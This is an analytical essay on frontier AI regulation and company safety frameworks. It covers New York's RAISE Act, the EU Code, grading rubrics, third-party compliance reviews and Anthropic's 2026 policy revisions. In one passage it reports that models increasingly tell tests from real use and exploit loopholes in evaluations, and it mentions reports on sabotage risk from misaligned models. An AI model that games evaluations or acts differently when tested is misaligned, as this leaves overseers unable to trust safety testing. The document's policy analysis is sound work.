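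New York's RAISE Act originally had a stronger principle. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 barred developers from deploying a frontier model if this would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law, but with a shorter deadline for reporting incidents than California's, at 72 hours. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

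Schuett and colleagues had also expected US federal agencies to write detailed reporting rules under President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, so their main American example no longer applies.

### Do the seven assumptions hold?

Schuett and colleagues rest their advice on seven assumptions and accept that more rules might be better if some of them are wrong.

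The GovAI researchers assume that the risks are poorly understood and changing quickly, which favours adaptable principles. Later evidence supports this. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that reliable testing before release had become harder, because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A law that had fixed a set of tests in 2024 might have given false reassurance by then. The AI Act's compute threshold of 10^25 operations may also become outdated. In July 2025, the people who drafted the Code's safety chapter warned that the threshold might soon cover hundreds of models, many of them well behind the frontier.

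The assumption that many safety practices are immature also favours principles, but it is less convincing for how companies organise themselves. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave twelve companies a median score of 18%, and calculated that a company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54%. The gap was widest in risk governance, where the median was 20% and the combined best practice 75%. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero. Other industries have had such officers for years, so a law could require one now. The EU Code comes close to requiring this, because it presumes that a company has allocated responsibility properly if, among other things, the executive in charge of monitoring risk does not also run research or products. Schuett and colleagues assess nine practices, none of them devoted to governance,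 so they may understate how much lawmakers can already specify.

Another assumption is that developers are best placed to invent new safeguards, which favours principles that leave them the choice. But developers also need a reason to invent them, and a principle provides one only if someone can reject poor safeguards. The same review found that companies tend to promise to develop safeguards instead of specifying them in advance, and that for loss of control they mostly describe open research directions.

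Schuett and colleagues also assume that developers' incentives conflict with the public interest. This calls for close oversight, but they think it is unclear whether it favours rules, which a company could game, or principles, which a company could stretch. Evidence of the conflict has grown, as some companies weakened their frameworks without clear justification, and most used phrases such as "as appropriate" for important decisions, including whether to pause. Because these frameworks were largely voluntary, they suggest what companies would write if the regulator never became active, but they do not show how companies would treat a legal principle under an active regulator.

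Two assumptions about regulators favour principles. The first is that regulators have limited expertise and information, and the second is that they are still better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. Under principles, companies would find the safeguards and regulators would only have to assess the result. There is good evidence for the first assumption. The Code's drafters, including Anderljung, said that the AI Office's safety unit should grow to 100 staff and the whole team implementing the Act to 200. They also complained that nobody there had the job of following developments at the frontier. They thought this could be fixed, since the UK's AI Security Institute had recruited experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind by paying well and hiring quickly.

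The claim that regulators are better at judging than at writing rules is the weakest part of the argument. Schuett and colleagues offer little support for it beyond saying that regulators have or will soon have some of the expertise and can ask outside experts for the rest. They acknowledge that principles usually cost more to enforce than rules, yet none of their eight questions asks whether the regulator can afford it. An understaffed agency could check whether a company encrypts its weights, but would find it much harder to judge a long technical argument that the company's misuse safeguards are good enough. A regulator's lack of expertise is therefore a reason not to write detailed rules, but also a reason not to rely on principles that only an expert can enforce. The whole approach depends on the recommendation to build up regulators, and until that happens, imperfect rules that officials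 can check may protect people better.

The last assumption is that frontier developers are rich enough to cope with legal uncertainty, which weakens one argument for rules. They probably do have the money, but uncertainty can still put companies off. ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching* reports that Meta declined to sign the EU Code, citing "legal uncertainties" and measures that it said went beyond the Act. The newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* counts 29 signatories, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and notes that xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. The assumption would also weaken if the compute threshold began to cover smaller developers. The Code's drafters had written for about 5 to 15 companies.

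### When rules would be better

Schuett and colleagues say a system with more rules would make sense if adequate safeguards exist and lawmakers can describe them, if people outside the companies, such as academics, can innovate on safeguards about as well as the companies can, or if legal certainty is a key aim. The rules could then list permitted training methods, ban particular capabilities or cap the computing power used in training. In 2024 they judged that these conditions did not hold overall, though some measures were ready.

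US nuclear regulation moved from specific requirements towards principles, the opposite of what the GovAI researchers expect for AI. The early requirements were meant to keep the risk of a meltdown acceptably low, but they did not prevent the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and many people thought them too burdensome. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission began the shift towards principles in the 1990s.

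The case shows that even expert regulators can write detailed rules that miss a serious danger. It is weaker evidence about where AI regulation should start. The US military had developed nuclear technology first, so the early nuclear regulators knew more than the industry. AI regulators start out knowing less than the companies, which makes it harder to write good rules and to tell whether a company has met a principle.

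## How specific should a company's own framework be, and who checks it?

Lawmakers in Europe and California have left most of the choice of safeguards to companies, so much depends on what companies write in their own frameworks. When Alaga and colleagues at GovAI write that developers specify safeguards for each level of risk and must pause at a red line, they are summarising what frameworks typically contained in 2024, not giving advice. They add that a framework could look quite different, for example by setting numerical limits on risk or having a separate red line for publishing a model's weights.

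Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, come closer to a recommendation. They want companies to replace optional clauses with if-then commitments. Anthropic had written that it "may also solicit external expert input", and they want it to state when it must do so. Google DeepMind had written that it expected its security measures "to evolve substantially". They suggest that it could leave the measures open but should name the sources it will learn from, how it will decide which measures to adopt, and who must put them in place.

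### A rubric for grading frameworks

Alaga and colleagues spell out each of their rubric's seven criteria with a few indicators, summarised here.

| Criterion | What earns a good grade |
|---|---|
| Credibility | A clear account of how the framework would keep risk acceptable, with evidence and expert agreement |
| Robustness | Safety margins, overlapping safeguards, stress tests and regular revision |
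| Feasibility | Commitments that the company has the technology, skills and money to meet |
| Compliance | Named owners, incentives, monitoring and oversight |
| Empowerment | Resources and independence for the staff who carry out the framework |
| Transparency | Clear and complete commitments, with reasons |
| External scrutiny | Expert reviews and audits of how the company implements the framework |

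An A means any improvement would be marginal, and an F means almost every part needs work. Graders could be experts answering a survey, a Delphi panel, or auditors with access to confidential information. Alaga and colleagues don't grade any real company.

Precision matters most directly for the transparency criterion, under which the description should be complete enough for a third party to implement the framework independently, much as scientists should be able to replicate an experiment. Precision also matters for compliance, because nobody can monitor a vague commitment, but the compliance indicators concern who is responsible more than which safeguards the company uses.

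An exact list of safeguards adds little to a framework's credibility without evidence that they would be enough. A framework is more robust if the company keeps revising it. But it is also more robust if the company adopts safeguards before a model reaches the threshold, which requires having already chosen some. A framework is less feasible if its promises depend on technology nobody has built. Describing safeguards for a distant capability in detail might therefore make a company's framework more transparent but less feasible.

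The rubric assigns no weights to its criteria, so it does not settle whether that trade is worth making. Alaga and colleagues do say that A grades on other criteria would not make up for Fs on credibility and robustness. They offer no sample commitments, and they admit that the criteria are hard to measure and probably incomplete, that neighbouring grades may be hard to tell apart, and that few people have the expertise to apply the criteria.

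### Choosing safeguards and then defending them

A safety case lets a company choose its own safeguards without others simply having to trust it. The company must argue from evidence that the system is safe enough with those safeguards in place. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the argument usually takes one of three forms: the model lacks the dangerous ability, the safeguards would prevent harm even if it has the ability, or the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful.

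If a model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon, the company can no longer argue that the model lacks the ability, so it has to show that its filters and monitoring would withstand determined attackers. It may replace a filter with a better one without rewriting its framework, but it then has to show that the new one is good enough. The company needs to decide in advance how strong its argument must be and who judges it, because otherwise it will be judging its own argument when it most wants to release the model.

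Anthropic's old framework required something similar once a model could fully automate an entry-level researcher's work. The company would have to make an "affirmative case" that it had mitigated the risks from misaligned models. In February, Anthropic (2026) reported in its log of policy changes that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but that ruling it out was becoming harder and more subjective than the company would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway. This is a sensible way to handle an uncertain threshold, because the company does the safety work without first having to prove that the model has crossed it.

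### Compliance reviews

Homewood and colleagues compare six kinds of firm that could check whether a company follows its framework. The Big Four accounting firms have long experience with such reviews and with handling confidential information, but know little about frontier AI. Specialist evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research know the models well but had never done a compliance review, so the researchers suggest pairing one with an accounting firm.

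Reviewers could examine organisation charts and board minutes, documents describing internal procedures, how staff actually work, or technical evidence such as system logs and test results. More access lets reviewers be more confident in their findings but also increases the risk of a leak. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020.

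The simplest way to grade compliance is to take each commitment as written and mark it, for instance, as met, partly met or not met. Alternatively, the company can first turn its commitments into controls that a reviewer can test. A commitment to keep a safety case accurate after release might become five yes-or-no checks, including whether two named employees monitor it and whether the company reviews its threat model every quarter. A third method rates the maturity of each process on a five-level scale, but according to the paper, this is more than a compliance review needs.

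Vague commitments make the first method nearly useless. The reviewer can spend time working out what the company meant, report that compliance is impossible to determine, or approve almost any behaviour. Controls solve this problem, and a company can keep them in internal documents while its public framework stays general. But outsiders then can't see whether the company has turned a serious promise into easy checks.

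Much also depends on what a company does after failing a review. In the "minimalist" version that Homewood and colleagues describe, an accounting firm reads high-level documents, and the company announces only that a review took place and delays nothing if it fails. A more ambitious version adds an evaluation firm, staff interviews and a yearly schedule, and the company holds back certain actions until it complies in a few key areas. They think leading companies could manage either version for a first review.

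A company that promises very little can pass any compliance review. An adequacy review assesses whether the framework and the company's implementation of it are good enough to deal with the risks. Homewood and colleagues leave adequacy to separate work, and Anthropic's May 2025 framework limited its roughly annual outside review to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

### The case for naming safeguards in advance

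In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that assesses AI companies' risk management, argue that companies should specify their safeguards in advance. Other dangerous industries learned largely from accidents, but some harms from AI could be irreversible. Dangerous capabilities might also appear suddenly, before a company has time to build safeguards, and outsiders can't assess a company's plan beforehand unless it has one. They also want companies to verify that their safeguards work and to keep checking after release.

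They scored twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, drawn from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. Two researchers did the initial scoring and two more checked it for consistency. Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33% and G42 with 24%, though SaferAI had helped to write G42's framework. Cohere came last with 8%.

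Companies scored poorly on safeguards. None scored above 10% for setting a measurable target for its misuse safeguards, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%, and none scored above 25% for showing that these safeguards would be sufficient.

These scores describe what companies have committed to and are weak evidence that specific commitments make models safer. The method gives "we will" more credit than "we may", so it assumes much of what a company arguing for flexibility would dispute. Stelling and colleagues also acknowledge that they assess whether a commitment is present, not how good it is.

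xAI's example supports them better. Its draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests, and the final framework, published that August, omitted those thresholds. Outsiders could see this only because xAI had written the thresholds down.

### The companies' case for flexibility

Anthropic's review of its first year, published in October 2024, gives a concrete argument for more flexible commitments. Anthropic had promised to test its models every three months and once finished three days late, partly to do the tests better. It had also mentioned a sixfold safety buffer in its testing, but found that existing methods couldn't confidently predict one. It concluded that it needed more flexibility and better tracking of compliance, and extended the testing interval to six months.

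The missed deadline is a weak argument against precision, because a three-day delay is easy to spot and forgive. The buffer is a stronger argument, because Anthropic had set a number for something it did not know how to measure.

At the same time, Anthropic published detailed plans for its next tier of safeguards, ASL-3, and labelled them non-binding. The plans included four layers of protection against misuse, a requirement that several people approve access to model weights, and decoy weights to catch intruders. The binding standards mostly described the result these measures had to achieve. Outsiders could therefore criticise the plans while Anthropic could still improve them. This meets one of SaferAI's concerns but not the demand for firm commitments.

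The three best-known frameworks mix exact and open commitments in different ways. The table describes the versions of OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored before February 2026. Its description of Anthropic's framework follows Williams and Freund's account of the version published that month. The security levels from RAND, a US think tank, rank defences by the attackers they can stop.

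| Company | Named in advance | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Filters, access controls and security for its chemical and biological thresholds, whatever competitors do | When it would adopt security against state attackers; whether it would ever pause |
| OpenAI | Detailed security measures for "High" capability; a halt to development at "Critical" capability | Which of its "potential safeguards" against misuse it will use; detailed measures for "Critical"; whether to withdraw released models |
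| Google DeepMind | RAND security levels matched to critical capabilities | Misuse safeguards, which "may include" those it lists; how much risk from misaligned models is acceptable |

OpenAI and Google DeepMind are more definite about their security measures than about their measures against misuse, which they mostly treat as options. Anthropic makes firm commitments on both, but only to protections it already had.

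### Anthropic's February 2026 revision

Anthropic had called its framework a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Most readers took this to mean that the company would pause if it couldn't keep the risk acceptable. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic published version 3.0, which no longer contained that language.

Anthropic's main reason was that if it paused to build safeguards and others did not, less careful developers would take the lead and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. It also argued that the old policy discouraged it from declaring that a model had reached a high threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, added that the highest RAND security level isn't currently achievable.

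Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it moves security against state attackers to the recommendations. Under the old policy, Anthropic started from strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors had weaker ones. It now starts from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if other companies strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

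In return, Anthropic promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its overall risk and its reasons for proceeding. It also promised to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals it calls "no hard commitments", and to make a significant effort to match any competitor whose safeguards are more effective at comparable cost.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many close observers think Anthropic broke its word, and that some now consider such commitments from any AI company worthless. Williams and Freund were also rather negative at first. They thought the change made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and worried that other companies would weaken their frameworks without becoming more transparent. They also objected that Anthropic still largely evaluates itself.

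Williams and Freund came to a more positive view by comparing three options for Anthropic. It could keep the promise and pause, which it said would mean falling behind. It could keep the promise but use an escape clause that let it lower its safeguards if competitors' were weaker. Or it could drop the promise openly and publish more about its risks, which is the option they prefer.

Their conclusion depends heavily on their belief that Anthropic was unlikely to pause anyway. Anyone who thought Anthropic had a fair chance of keeping its promise would see a greater loss. The researchers accept that the promise meant deploying an unsafe model would do more damage to Anthropic's reputation, and that a Risk Report disclosing unacceptable risk would cause less alarm than a pause. They would have liked more unconditional commitments, such as minimum spending on safety goals or board approval before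 releasing highly capable models, neither of which requires specifying technical safeguards.

The argument from competition also differs from the one about the sixfold buffer. It is a reason to make a commitment conditional, but not to leave the safeguards undefined.

Anthropic has since made several smaller changes. In April it reported meeting two Roadmap goals. One of them had been only to launch ambitious security research projects, and Anthropic replaced it with more detailed goals. It also stated more clearly that it remains free to pause, and gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from the board, the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July.

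### The threshold for AI-accelerated research

The revised framework faced a significant test in November 2026, over how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that version 3.4 sets two conditions for this threshold. Anthropic must observe or expect progress in overall capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI must plausibly be the cause.

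METR (2026) had already questioned Anthropic's analysis of this risk in May, when it found that the company's February Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion. The report relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions, and missed the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating it fully. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. These reviews are closer to adequacy reviews than to compliance reviews, because METR assessed whether the company's reasoning was sound.

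On 5 November, METR also published its own estimate, based on extensive access to internal data. According to the summary in Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's main finding was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the project, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

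Anthropic had told investors earlier that week that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it said in an amended filing for its planned share sale that it had met it. Anthropic based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current ones.

So even a numerical threshold left a lot to judgement. METR's range runs from well below a doubling to well above it, and a company allowed to rely on expectations has some choice in when to declare the threshold met. Outsiders also can't easily check METR's estimate. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to disclose the redactions and state its main conclusions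 about risk, so readers know roughly what is missing but have to trust METR's reading of it.

The consequences for Anthropic were mild. When it introduced the threshold in version 3.0, it committed to pursuing the relevant goals in its Roadmap once it reached that threshold. It only recommends that the industry make a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely. Anthropic no longer promises to make the affirmative case that its old policy required.
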